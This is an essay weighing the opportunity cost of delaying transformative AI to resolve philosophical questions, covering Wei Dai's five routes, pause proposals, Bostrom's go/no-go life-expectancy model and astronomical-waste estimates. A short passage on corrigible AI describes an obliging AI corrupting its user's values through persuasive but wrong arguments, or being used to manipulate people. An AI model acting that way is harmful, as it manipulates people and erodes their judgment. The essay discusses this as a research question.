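# The opportunity cost of delaying transformative AI to resolve philosophical questions

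## The proposal to delay AI in order to settle philosophical questions

Some philosophers and writers on AI risk argue that humanity should not build its most powerful AI systems until it better understands ethics and philosophical reasoning in general. For example, a group of governments might have to decide whether to allow a very capable AI system into use. If they allow it this year, the system may soon speed up medical progress and make people much richer, but it will act on answers to moral questions that philosophers still dispute. If they wait thirty years, philosophers may settle some of those questions, but in the meantime people will die of diseases the system could have cured, and a country outside the group may build its own.

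Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term covers a wide range of systems, up to superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The opportunity cost of waiting is the good that earlier AI would have done. Advocates of delay want to prevent lock-in, a state in which values or institutions are so entrenched that nobody can correct them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value, so locking in bad values can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. A rich and contented civilisation could still have permanently lost most of that value.

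### Dai's argument and its five routes

Much of this debate goes back to Wei Dai, who worked in cryptography before turning to decision theory and AI. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, starts from the premise that a good long-run future requires correct answers to many philosophical questions that humans find hard. Dai first saw three ways in which a civilisation with advanced AI could come by those answers, and other people later suggested two more. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* lists all five:

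1. Humans solve the important problems first and program the solutions into the AI. Past attempts give little hope of doing this quickly. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) Dai looks back on years of work, by many people, on the foundations of probability and decision theory, and counts some progress and no full solution.
2. Humans solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell when it has gone wrong, and program that into the AI, which then does the rest. They would have to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they now understand mathematical reasoning. In 2023 Dai could find almost nobody else working on this, and one critic who replied doubted that there is any correct way of doing philosophy to discover.
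3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or consults simulations of them. It may then learn their mistakes as well.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress some time after AI arrives and before anyone settles space, and humans spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with AI help. The agreement has to be worldwide and has to last.
5. AI systems are corrigible, meaning that they let the people responsible for them correct, retrain or stop them. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AI systems keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they have the answers. For this to work there must be enough such users, and ignorance must not cause a disaster in the meantime.

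If humans program metaphilosophy into an AI, or have it learn philosophy from them, AI systems, rather than humans, will probably settle the major moral and strategic questions. Corrigible AI, the option that drew the most discussion, leaves those decisions with people. Dai's main worry about it is value corruption, in which manipulation or bad arguments change people's values in ways they would reject if they understood the change. This can happen even when the AI is perfectly obedient. Someone may use AI to manipulate others on purpose, and an obliging AI may corrupt its user's values accidentally by giving them persuasive but wrong arguments.

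It also matters whom the AI obeys. Dai points out that if competing companies sell AI that obeys its users, every user has to be careful about philosophy. If the AI obeys a few overseers instead, they hold tremendous power, which may itself corrupt them. Having the AI check with its overseer whenever it is unsure does not obviously help, because its questions can also corrupt the overseer.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the argument for a newsletter, was more hopeful. Shah treated deliberate manipulation as a problem of incentives, which policy might handle, and expected that a corrigible AI would take care not to cause values to drift if a cautious overseer warned it about the risk. Shah also asked why the overseer and the AI could not work out metaphilosophy together. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI built before humans have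 made much progress on it probably won't help much, and that people are unlikely to reverse any corruption that happens in the meantime. Shah considered this a crux and leaned the other way, but called the intuitions behind that view fragile and probably wrong, and neither of them had much evidence to offer in 2019.

Two other commenters questioned how much philosophy a good future needs. William S suggested that solving the problems well enough for a pretty good future might be fairly easy, even if the best possible future is out of reach. Dai granted a significant chance of such luck but thought it unwise to rely on it. Shmi cited a precedent from physics, quantum electrodynamics, which became the most precise theory there is even though, on Shmi's account, its mathematics is still inconsistent. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because physicists could check their results by experiment,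 and it's hard to say what would serve that purpose in ethics.

If five routes each had an independent 30% chance of working, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of them works. Dai's pessimism therefore depends on the routes failing together. I think the best reason to expect that is the one Dai gives, that the same few obstacles affect most of the routes.

Anyone who takes the time to do philosophy first is at a disadvantage in commercial and military competition. People whose judgment fails when they gain new powers and face new arguments are a problem whether they write the answers to the philosophical questions, serve as the example the AI follows, or give it orders.

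If all of this is right, the target is small. But the case for delay also depends on whether extra time would help humanity hit it.

### The questions at issue

Dai has published two lists of open problems, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019) and *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025). Together they have dozens of entries, including decision theory, metaethics and infinite value. Population ethics and the moral status of digital minds come up more often in the wider literature.

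- **Decision theory** asks what makes a choice rational, including cases in which other agents can read or predict the chooser's reasoning, as AI systems might with each other's code.
- **Metaethics** asks what moral claims are, and whether any of them are true independently of what people think. The answer bears on whether a long inquiry has anything to find.
- **Infinite value** is a problem for anyone who wants to add up the good in the world. If the universe is infinite, the total may be infinite whatever anyone does, and the sum no longer ranks one action above another.
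- **The moral status of digital minds** is the question of whether software can have interests that matter morally, and how much they matter. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers minds with at least human moral status, and notes how easily and quickly software can be copied, so a mistake about one such mind could recur in billions. The moral philosopher Will MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings was something about which MacAskill had "no clue".
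- **Population ethics** asks how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people.

Population ethics is the clearest example of how a wrong philosophical answer could shape what a powerful AI does. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) contrasts two leading theories. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. On a critical-level view, each life contributes its welfare minus some threshold, so a life below the threshold makes the world worse even if the person living it is glad to be alive.

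Suppose the critical-level view's threshold is 5, and an AI can create either 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each or 10 trillion digital minds with a welfare of 1 each. On the total view, the people have a value of 1 trillion and the minds 10 trillion, so the AI should create the minds. On the critical-level view, the people have a value of 950 billion and the minds minus 40 trillion, which is worse than an empty universe. If designers built an AI to follow the total view and it worked as intended, it would fill space with barely happy minds.

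*How hard to achieve is eutopia* adds that on most such issues, no option is safe on every reasonable moral view. *No Easy Eutopia* describes the view that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value possible, in which case a philosophical mistake would lose much of it. If a wide range of futures would instead be nearly as good as the best one, waiting for better philosophy gains little.

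### Three kinds of delay

People who argue about delaying AI often mean different things by it. Some want developers to stop building the most capable systems for a time. Moore and Gottlieb's *Alignment* quotes an open letter from March 2023 that called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent pessimists about AI, want a global ban with no end date. Halting development in these ways would also delay whatever good the systems would have done.

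Others would let developers build the system and then delay its deployment. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) divides the time before launch into the years until the system exists and a deliberate pause after that. Bostrom expects safety work to be more productive during the pause, because researchers can study the real system instead of extrapolating from weaker ones. In many of Bostrom's models, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

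A third proposal is to use the AI and postpone only the irreversible steps, above all the settlement of space. During this period, called the long reflection, humanity would be safe from extinction and would work out what is valuable. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord are its best-known advocates. *The Most Important Thing We'll Ever Do* describes a version in which superintelligent AI philosophers spend a long time on ethics before anyone takes over space in pursuit of a goal.

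A long reflection would avoid most of the deaths that count against delaying AI, because AI could already be curing diseases while people reflected. It would still risk astronomical waste, the future good lost by settling space later than possible. A good argument for reflecting before settling space therefore supports delaying AI only if one can also show that building or deploying the AI is itself an irreversible step.

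*Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the objection that nearly eliminating existential risk would itself require irreversible decisions about global governance, human enhancement and space, which people were supposed to reflect on first. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the concern that restrictions on physical progress could weaken people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. The economist Robin Hanson rejects the long reflection outright.

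The proposed lengths differ by a factor of about two million:

| Proposal | What waits | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter of March 2023 | Training of systems beyond GPT-4 | At least six months |
| Bostrom | Deployment of a finished system | Often months to a few years |
| Dai | Irreversible steps, during a long reflection | Fairly likely at least a century |
| Ord | The same | Centuries or more |
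| MacAskill | The same | Perhaps a million years |

In a 2019 post, Dai wrote of "thousands or millions of years", a range Dai thought came from an interview with MacAskill. In the comments, Dai gave a figure of a century, and added that the difference hardly matters for strategy. MacAskill reasons that ten thousand years is only 0.001 per cent of a billion-year future, much as a few minutes' thought is a tiny part of a career. A civilisation safe from extinction could therefore wait that long and lose little of its future, but this is not an estimate of how long the philosophy would take.

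### Dai's preferred plan

Dai would rather not rely on reflection that begins after AI arrives, and prefers to pause AI development for several decades or more while humans become more intelligent and then tackle the open problems. The method Dai mentions most is embryo selection, in which parents using fertility treatment choose among embryos partly by genetic predictions. Governments would subsidise it so that the gain is widely shared, and after a few generations people would build the AI or decide what else to do. Three generations of 25 years each would take 75 years, and the first children could not contribute for at least two decades. Dai regards this as the best scenario available, apart from the problems turning out to be easy.

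The delay has to be long for another reason. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* claims that short pauses have surprisingly little value compared with long ones, because AI could go wrong in many separate ways. If a good future requires solutions to ten problems, a pause long enough to solve only five may leave the outcome almost as bad as with no pause.

### Philosophy and technical safety

Technical safety work tries to make an AI system reliably do what its developers intend, while the philosophical questions concern what they ought to intend. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, treat these questions as the normative part of the alignment problem, and judge from humanity's moral record that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. The two kinds of work sometimes overlap. For instance, protecting users from value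 corruption requires both engineering and some account of what makes an argument good.

Most proposals for a pause are motivated by safety. Yudkowsky and Soares want their ban because they expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. In Bostrom's models, too, waiting helps by lowering the probability that the launch ends in catastrophe. Support for these pauses is therefore weak evidence of support for a pause to settle philosophical questions. That pause would probably have to last longer, because safety researchers can at least test a system, while nobody has a comparable test for whether a theory of population ethics is correct.

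A pause for safety might also end too early for Dai's purposes. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai describes some problems as legible, meaning that company leaders and policymakers can understand them and are unlikely to allow deployment while these problems look unsolved. Leaders may go ahead without noticing problems that are obscure or fall into a common blind spot, and many of the philosophical problems are of this kind.

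### When another year is worth it

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can put off a risky operation. Surgeons may become more skilled while the patient waits, but the patient may die first. By the same reasoning, delaying AI for another year to work on philosophy is justified only if that year's expected gain exceeds its expected loss.

The gain from delaying AI for another year of thought is the resulting reduction in the chance of a permanent mistake, multiplied by what the mistake would destroy. The downsides include receiving AI's benefits a year later and the chance that a less careful developer moves ahead. They also include a year of background hazard, which is the yearly chance of death or existential catastrophe from causes other than the delayed AI.

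How these weigh against each other depends partly on whose interests count. The person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, so deaths during the delay weigh heavily. The impersonal view also counts the good of possible future lives whose existence depends on our choice, so a permanent mistake can outweigh almost everything else. If Dai is right about short pauses, judging the delay only one year at a time can mislead, because each of the first ten years might fail the test even though a fifty-year delay would pass it. The delay therefore has to be weighed as a whole as well.

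## Deaths and benefits forgone while waiting

Bostrom uses a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. At that rate, 1.9 billion people would die during a thirty-year delay, and 4.7 billion during the 75 years that three generations of Dai's embryo selection would take. The delay itself would cause fewer deaths than these totals, because AI would not have saved everyone.

### Deaths during a delay and deaths caused by it

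A post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, gives a slightly lower figure of 150,000 deaths a day. Its author regards nearly all of them as preventable, in some sense, with sufficiently advanced technology, but still wants AI development to go much slower. The number of lives lost to a delay depends on the share of these deaths that AI-driven medicine would prevent. The table applies three possible shares to Bostrom's figure, assuming that annual deaths stay constant and that ordinary medicine would not have saved the same people.

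| Share of deaths AI would prevent | One-year delay | Ten-year delay | Thirty-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 million | 62 million | 186 million |
| 50% | 31 million | 310 million | 930 million |
| 90% | 56 million | 560 million | 1.7 billion |

The lag between the arrival of superintelligence and its treatments reaching patients also affects which people die because of a delay, but if the lag is fixed, their number stays about the same. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2030 and its cures reach hospitals in 2040. If governments delay superintelligence by a year, the cures arrive in 2041, and the delay kills the people who die of curable diseases in the year between. It doesn't affect those who die in the 2030s, because the cures would come too late for them anyway.

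The number does fall if something other than research is delaying cures. For example, if hospitals can run only so many trials a year and promising drugs are already queuing for them, AI that arrives a year earlier will mostly lengthen the queue. A long lag also gives ordinary medicine more time to find some of the same cures.

A decade's delay could lead to hundreds of millions of premature deaths if AI-driven medicine works very well, and tens of millions if it is a modest success. These estimates are more defensible than that of Matthew Barnett, a critic of proposals to pause AI, who has claimed that a pause that set back major medical discoveries by a decade could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people alive today. About 62 million people die each year from all causes, or 620 million in a decade. Barnett's figure is therefore about 60 per cent too high even if AI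 would have prevented every one of those deaths, and more than three times too high if it would have prevented half. Annual deaths will probably rise as populations age, but they would have to average 100 million to reach a billion in a decade, and some of the people who die will be children born after the pause began, whom Barnett doesn't count.

### How fast a discovery reaches patients

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a current example of the lag. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with generative AI, announced on 9 September 2026 that it had given the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large, late-stage test that usually comes before approval. The company calls this the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. It also reports that in an earlier, smaller trial, patients who took 60 milligrams a day could breathe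 out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than when they started.

Even after AI has found the drug and an early trial has gone well, most patients still have to wait for the results of a large trial. A gain in lung capacity over 12 weeks does not yet show that the drug helps anyone live longer.

Planned Obsolescence is more optimistic about speed. It argues that anyone who thought humans might cure cancer by 2200 should see a good chance of a cure within years of AI being able to do human researchers' work. This is plausible for the research, since AI could do many decades of thinking in a short time. Trials are harder to shorten because researchers have to wait to see how patients respond, and a treatment for ageing might need the longest trials. A superintelligence might predict a drug's effects so well that regulators accept shorter trials, but rentosertib is not evidence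 for or against that.

Bostrom also thinks that AI systems, at least those just short of superintelligence, are unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must pass trials and then reach patients worldwide.

### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Counting deaths gives a 95-year-old the same weight as a child, although the child loses far more years. Bostrom's simplest model compares years of life instead. The choice is between launching superintelligence now, with a probability x of killing everyone immediately, and never launching it.

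Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom gets this by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of 73, and rounding. With superintelligence, Bostrom supposes, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at about that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, or 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, since 1 divided by 0.0007 is roughly 1,400. Launching raises life expectancy if

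(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true as long as x is below about 97 per cent.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. It has four quantities besides x:

- m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, here 1/40.
- m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, here 1/1,400.
- q₀ is a positive number for how good a year of life is without superintelligence.
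- q₁ is the same for a year of life after a successful launch.

If the yearly chance of dying stays constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance. Never launching is then worth q₀/m₀ to the average person, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching comes out ahead if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

The result depends heavily on how much life AI would add. Bostrom also works out the case in which it adds only 20 years, perhaps because nobody finds a way to stop ageing:

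| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

If AI added only five years to people's lives and made life no better, the break-even risk would be 11 per cent. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends on assuming that superintelligence would more or less abolish ageing.

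These percentages are break-even points for life expectancy. Bostrom does not recommend accepting such risks, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The model leaves out the option of launching later. If the risk is 50 per cent today and two years of work would lower it to 40 per cent, people should wait, even though 50 per cent is far below the break-even point. Bostrom's later models include that option.

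The go/no-go model is also limited as a guide to delaying for philosophy, because its x covers only launches that kill everyone, and the mistakes Dai worries about might kill nobody. Such a mistake would instead lower q₁ in the formula. If mistaken values made life after the launch half as good as life now, but still 1,400 years long, the break-even risk would fall only from 97.1 to 94.3 per cent, so launching would still easily beat never launching.

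People alive today may still have reason to avoid the mistake, since it would deprive each of them of the equivalent of 700 years of life at its present quality. About 8 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people would die during a ten-year delay, so the average person would gain from waiting if ten years of philosophy were certain to prevent the mistake. Self-interest can therefore justify a philosophical delay, but only if the mistake would make living people's own lives much worse and the delay would have a good chance of preventing it. The formula doesn't apply if a mistake could make life worse than death, because it requires both quality weights to be positive.

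Assuming a constant yearly death risk of 1 in 40 overstates the losses from a short delay. At that rate, about 205 million of the people now alive would die in the first year, more than three times the actual number. Real deaths are fewer at first because most people are still far from old age. This simplification doesn't affect the go/no-go comparison, which depends only on average lifespans.

### Who gains from speed

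Remaining life expectancy varies widely around the average of 40 years. An 80-year-old with eight years left will probably die during a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 1 per cent chance of dying in that time. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. The old and sick may not live long enough for the odds of a successful launch to improve, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose if the launch fails.

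Age matters more when the benefit is smaller. If a successful launch gives everyone 1,400 years, the break-even risk is 99 per cent for someone with eight years left and 96 per cent for someone with 55. If it adds only 20 years to each life, the figures fall to 71 and 27 per cent. With modest medical gains, a risk that makes sense for an old person could therefore be far too high for a young one.

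Many people who think about public policy hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this prioritarian view favours an earlier launch than treating everyone's gains equally, since the worse off tend to be those who gain from speed. Poor countries have younger populations, and young people can wait longer, but people in the poorest countries also die earlier. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years. The gap in remaining years among people already alive is much smaller, but according to Bostrom it does not close.

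The argument becomes less clear once length of life itself counts towards how well off someone is. Bostrom considers four ways of counting it:

- If people with fewer years left are worse off, the old get extra weight and the best launch date moves earlier.
- If people who have lived fewer years so far are worse off, the young get extra weight and the date moves later. Bostrom rejects this with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive the only dose of a drug. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just from having lived less.
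- If people with shorter lives in total are worse off, the date moves earlier in rich countries, because today's young can expect decades of further medical progress. In poor countries the effect is unclear.
- If a life is more or less complete at about 70, further years add little, and the date moves much later. The young could lose the chance of a full life, and most of the promised 1,400 years would have little value.

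Bostrom thinks the last view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now tend to come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living even when they are ill, but much weaker evidence on whether the nine-hundredth year of a life is worth as much as the fiftieth.

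All of this also assumes that the treatments reach the people who need them most. If rich countries got them twenty years before poor ones, launching early would do much less for the worst off, and many of the people with the strongest claim to an early launch would die before they benefited.

### Preferences the model leaves out

When Bostrom posted the paper on a forum, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want more than a long and pleasant life. They also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. A patient facing risky surgery can act on such preferences, but in Kulveit's view, the decision in the model is made by a planner who ignores them.

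Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences. Concern for children and grandchildren favours a later launch, but people also love their parents and grandparents, who will die sooner, and Bostrom thought the two might roughly cancel out. People also want to live in a world they understand, but most already can't explain how their devices work, and AI might explain the world to them better. Bostrom did not counter the wish for humanity to survive, which would need a separate analysis that he set aside in the paper.

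We can roughly estimate how much that wish would matter by measuring it in years of one's own life. Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as V extra years for themselves, and that humanity is sure to survive if nobody launches superintelligence. Never launching is worth 40 + V, and launching is worth (1 − x) × (1,400 + V). If V is 1,400, the break-even risk falls from 97 to 49 per cent. To bring it down to 10 per cent, V would have to be about 12,000 years, or only 140 years if AI adds just 20 years of life. So the objection is powerful when the medical benefit is modest, but when the benefit is huge, it leads to caution only for people who care enormously about humanity's future.

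The model may also overstate how much people want very long lives. It treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40, although, as Bostrom admits, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Later versions of the model make each extra year count for less than the one before, at a rate Bostrom describes as typical of health economics research. This rate lowers the break-even risk in the go/no-go model only to about 93 per cent. Someone with these preferences and 40 years left would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and 80 years, but would accept one between immediate death and a little over 100 years, which still seems bolder than most people are.

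In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is more hostile. Häggström suspects that average people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000, but cites no survey. In the forum discussion, one commenter offered some evidence against this, citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Another commenter replied to this line of argument that people can care less about future generations than about themselves without being indifferent to extinction.

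One objection is that the go/no-go model would have favoured a medieval generation accepting a 5 per cent chance of living 1,400 years and a 95 per cent chance of extinction. The gamble offers an average of 70 years, more than the 40 they could otherwise expect, but if they had taken it, probably nobody would be alive today. A commenter who made a similar point thought it absurd to base public decisions on a person-affecting view. Bostrom replied that governments in practice come closer to serving their current citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live, and that it is useful to work out what a view implies without endorsing it. He told Kulveit that the person-affecting view might be one component of a more plausible position.

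Häggström regards that kind of answer as an evasion, because the paper can encourage people to rush ahead while its author answers complaints by pointing to the sentence that limits the analysis to existing people. Kulveit made nearly the same prediction, and Bostrom granted that it was plausible. The complaint is partly fair. The paper states its limits early and repeats them at the end, but its conclusion also says unconditionally that the right comparison for superintelligence is surgery for a fatal illness.

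Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for a solid majority of the world's population. When Kulveit raised a related point about the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that an analysis can inform whoever makes a choice without saying who should make it. That is a reasonable defence of the paper, though it leaves open whether anyone may launch the technology without consent. But the people who would die during a delay have not consented to the delay either. Requiring consent therefore favours waiting only if imposing a risk of death on people is worse than withholding a cure from them.

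### Killing and letting die

Many people believe killing someone is worse than failing to save them. If they are right, deaths from a reckless launch should count for more than the same number of deaths from diseases that AI might have cured.

One participant in the forum discussion argued that a government that slows AI may fail to prevent deaths, but the diseases cause them. Similarly, a cancer patient can sue the factory whose pollution caused the cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. An opponent of pausing replied that a pause is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation, because the government would use force to stop people who were willing to help. The first participant answered that a surgeon who walks out in the middle of an operation also harms the patient, so force can't be what makes the difference. On this view, the difference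 is that the surgeon's patient has a claim to the treatment, while nobody yet has a claim to the discoveries of a future AI.

Drug regulation is a closer comparison than the factory or the surgeon. Regulators prohibit the sale of rentosertib until its Phase 3 trial ends, and some patients may die who would have lived longer with it. Few people call this killing, but most would agree that the deaths count against the rule and that the trial must achieve enough to justify them. The same standard seems right for a delay in AI. Its supporters would not be guilty of killing anyone, but they would still have to show that the delay achieves enough to justify the deaths.

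The distinction also counts against a risky launch. In a footnote, Bostrom allows x to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. A critic pointed out that, under the go/no-go model, a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is therefore exactly as good as one that certainly kills 97 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could carry on the human race.

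Bostrom answered that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technological progress continue, even if the outcomes are equally good by some measure. This is a fair reply, but it relies on the same distinction that makes deaths during a delay less serious than killings. It also works only if launching counts as letting something happen, and developers who deploy a system they know may kill everyone are imposing the risk themselves, much like the owners of the factory.

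### What medicine could do during a pause

A reader of Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution* replied that curing cancer does not require artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what humans can, and that there is a middle ground between racing to build it and stopping AI altogether. If so, the table at the start of this section overstates the deaths caused by a delay. The share of deaths that narrower AI and ordinary medicine would prevent in the meantime should be subtracted from the share that superintelligence would prevent. If superintelligence would prevent 70 per cent of deaths and the alternatives 20 per cent, each year of delay would lead to about 31 million additional deaths instead of 43 million.

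Bostrom accepts that progress of this kind could justify a much longer wait. Suppose people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years to launch would then expose them to five years at today's risk of death and 45 years at about a tenth of it. That is roughly the same risk as nine and a half years at today's rate, so most people now alive could expect to see the launch.

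Critics noticed that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it models the progress of safety research in great detail. In the discussion, Bostrom added that progress against ageing has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Rentosertib offers a little support for this, since a company found it using specialised tools that were nowhere near superintelligence. But it treats one lung disease, which is far from a general treatment for ageing.

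How much a pause would delay medical benefits also depends on what it forbids. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, which could hold back medical AI too. A pause on training only the most capable general systems would leave companies like Insilico free to continue their work. If developers had already built a superintelligence and were holding it back from general use, they might even let it design drugs under close supervision, as Bostrom suggests in passing. This would particularly suit a delay for philosophical reasons, because developers would not need to resolve questions such as population ethics before using it to find a treatment for lung disease.

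## What delay costs the long-run future

On the impersonal view, delaying AI also affects people who do not exist yet, who could vastly outnumber the 8.2 billion alive today. If humanity settles space later, some of the resources future people could have used will already have gone to waste. If a nuclear war or a pandemic wipes out humanity during the delay, those people will never live.

### Lives lost per second

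Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many possible lives each second of delay costs. Stars are pouring energy into empty space, and a civilisation that had spread among them could use it to support people. Bostrom counts only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way:

1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars, or ten trillion.
2. A planet-sized computer that drew its power from one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second.
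3. A human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸.
4. If each mind lives for about a century, a century's delay costs 10³⁸ lives. That is 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom gives as roughly 10²⁹.

For people who doubt that simulated minds could have lives worth counting, Bostrom also supposes that 10 billion biological humans live around each star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would still mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

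Bostrom rejects the conclusion that these figures favour developing technology as fast as possible, because a late start would lose only a small part of the future, while an existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If their resources would last for one billion, starting 10 million years late wastes 1 per cent of that time. An extra percentage point of existential risk loses about as much in expectation, so Bostrom concludes that lowering the risk by one point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. By the same reckoning, a thirty-year delay would be justified if it lowered existential risk by 0.000003 percentage points.

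The number of lives cancels out of this comparison, so it hardly matters if Bostrom's estimates are wrong by a factor of a million. A non-utilitarian who cares about friendship or artistic achievement can reason in the same way, provided they add up the good in different lives and do not discount it for coming later.

Bostrom thinks the argument still holds if later lives are discounted somewhat, but the figure of 10 million years does not. If postponing the future by a year makes it 1 per cent less valuable, a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk justifies a delay of only about one year. Even a discount rate of 0.01 per cent reduces the figure to about a century. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting because it gives less weight to a person's suffering if that person lives later.

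### Galaxies moving out of reach

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a spacecraft that leaves today can never reach the most distant galaxies, even at nearly the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how quickly this shrinks the region that humanity could ever reach. That region is now a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, containing about 20 billion galaxies. The radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Because a sphere's volume depends on the cube of its radius, the fraction of the volume lost each year is three times 1/16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion.

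About three galaxies move out of reach each year. Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that this is not a reason to rush, because what matters is the share of humanity's potential that is lost, and that share is tiny. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of 50 million years about 1 per cent. Only much longer delays would lose a large share. A billion years would lose about 20 per cent, and after 150 billion years only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain within reach. The percentages are nearly the same for any spacecraft that travels at more than 2 per cent of the speed of light.

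By this measure, a year's delay is therefore worth it if it improves the chance of a successful start by one part in 5 billion, or improves what people do in each galaxy by the same proportion. Dai's embryo selection plan, which would take 75 years, would need an improvement of about one part in 67 million.

Bostrom is mainly concerned with energy that goes to waste, and Ord with galaxies that become unreachable. Their estimates are still roughly similar: losing 1 per cent of the future would take a delay of 10 million years by Bostrom's calculation and 50 million by Ord's. Ord also gives a reason to think the wasted energy matters less than it seems. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling towards a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy, so a civilisation that learned to use matter that efficiently would lose little from the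 wasted starlight.

Ord's calculation relies on the standard model of cosmology, in which the dark energy that accelerates the universe's expansion has a constant density. If the expansion eventually stopped accelerating, there might be no limit to the number of reachable galaxies, and a civilisation would lose even less by waiting. If dark energy instead grew denser, the expansion would one day tear galaxies and even atoms apart, and a civilisation would have less time. That would still be billions of years away, so a few decades would be a tiny fraction of the time available.

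### Progress that brings the end closer

Cosmic expansion would reduce the resources a future civilisation can use, but a delay also affects how good life is in the meantime. Economists usually assume that faster progress is a lasting benefit, because every later generation lives in a more advanced society than it otherwise would. Ord questions this in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), arguing that the benefit depends on what eventually ends civilisation.

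Suppose a civilisation lasts five centuries, and its quality of life is 1 in the first century, 2 in the second and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. Now suppose a burst of progress lets it skip the first century's conditions and start at 2. If an asteroid will destroy it on a fixed date, it still gets five centuries, and the total rises to 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 20. But if it will destroy itself with a weapon it invents after reaching level 5, it also invents the weapon a century early, and the total falls to 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14.

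Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely. Progress wouldn't change the date of an asteroid impact or the death of the Sun, but faster progress might bring nuclear war or the exhaustion of resources sooner. Ord also allows for endings whose timing depends partly on progress and partly on factors unrelated to it.

The example concerns all kinds of progress at once, whereas a philosophical delay would hold back AI while philosophers carried on working. Ord calls speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others "differential progress", and treats the case for it as a separate question. His reasoning is still useful here. If superintelligence would destroy civilisation a fixed number of years after its launch, a ten-year delay would give humanity ten more years at today's quality of life. If something unrelated to progress will end civilisation, the same delay would replace ten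 years at the highest quality of life with ten years at today's. Both effects are small compared with a future of millions of years. Far more depends on whether philosophers use the ten years to prevent a disastrous launch, and on whether something else destroys humanity before they finish.

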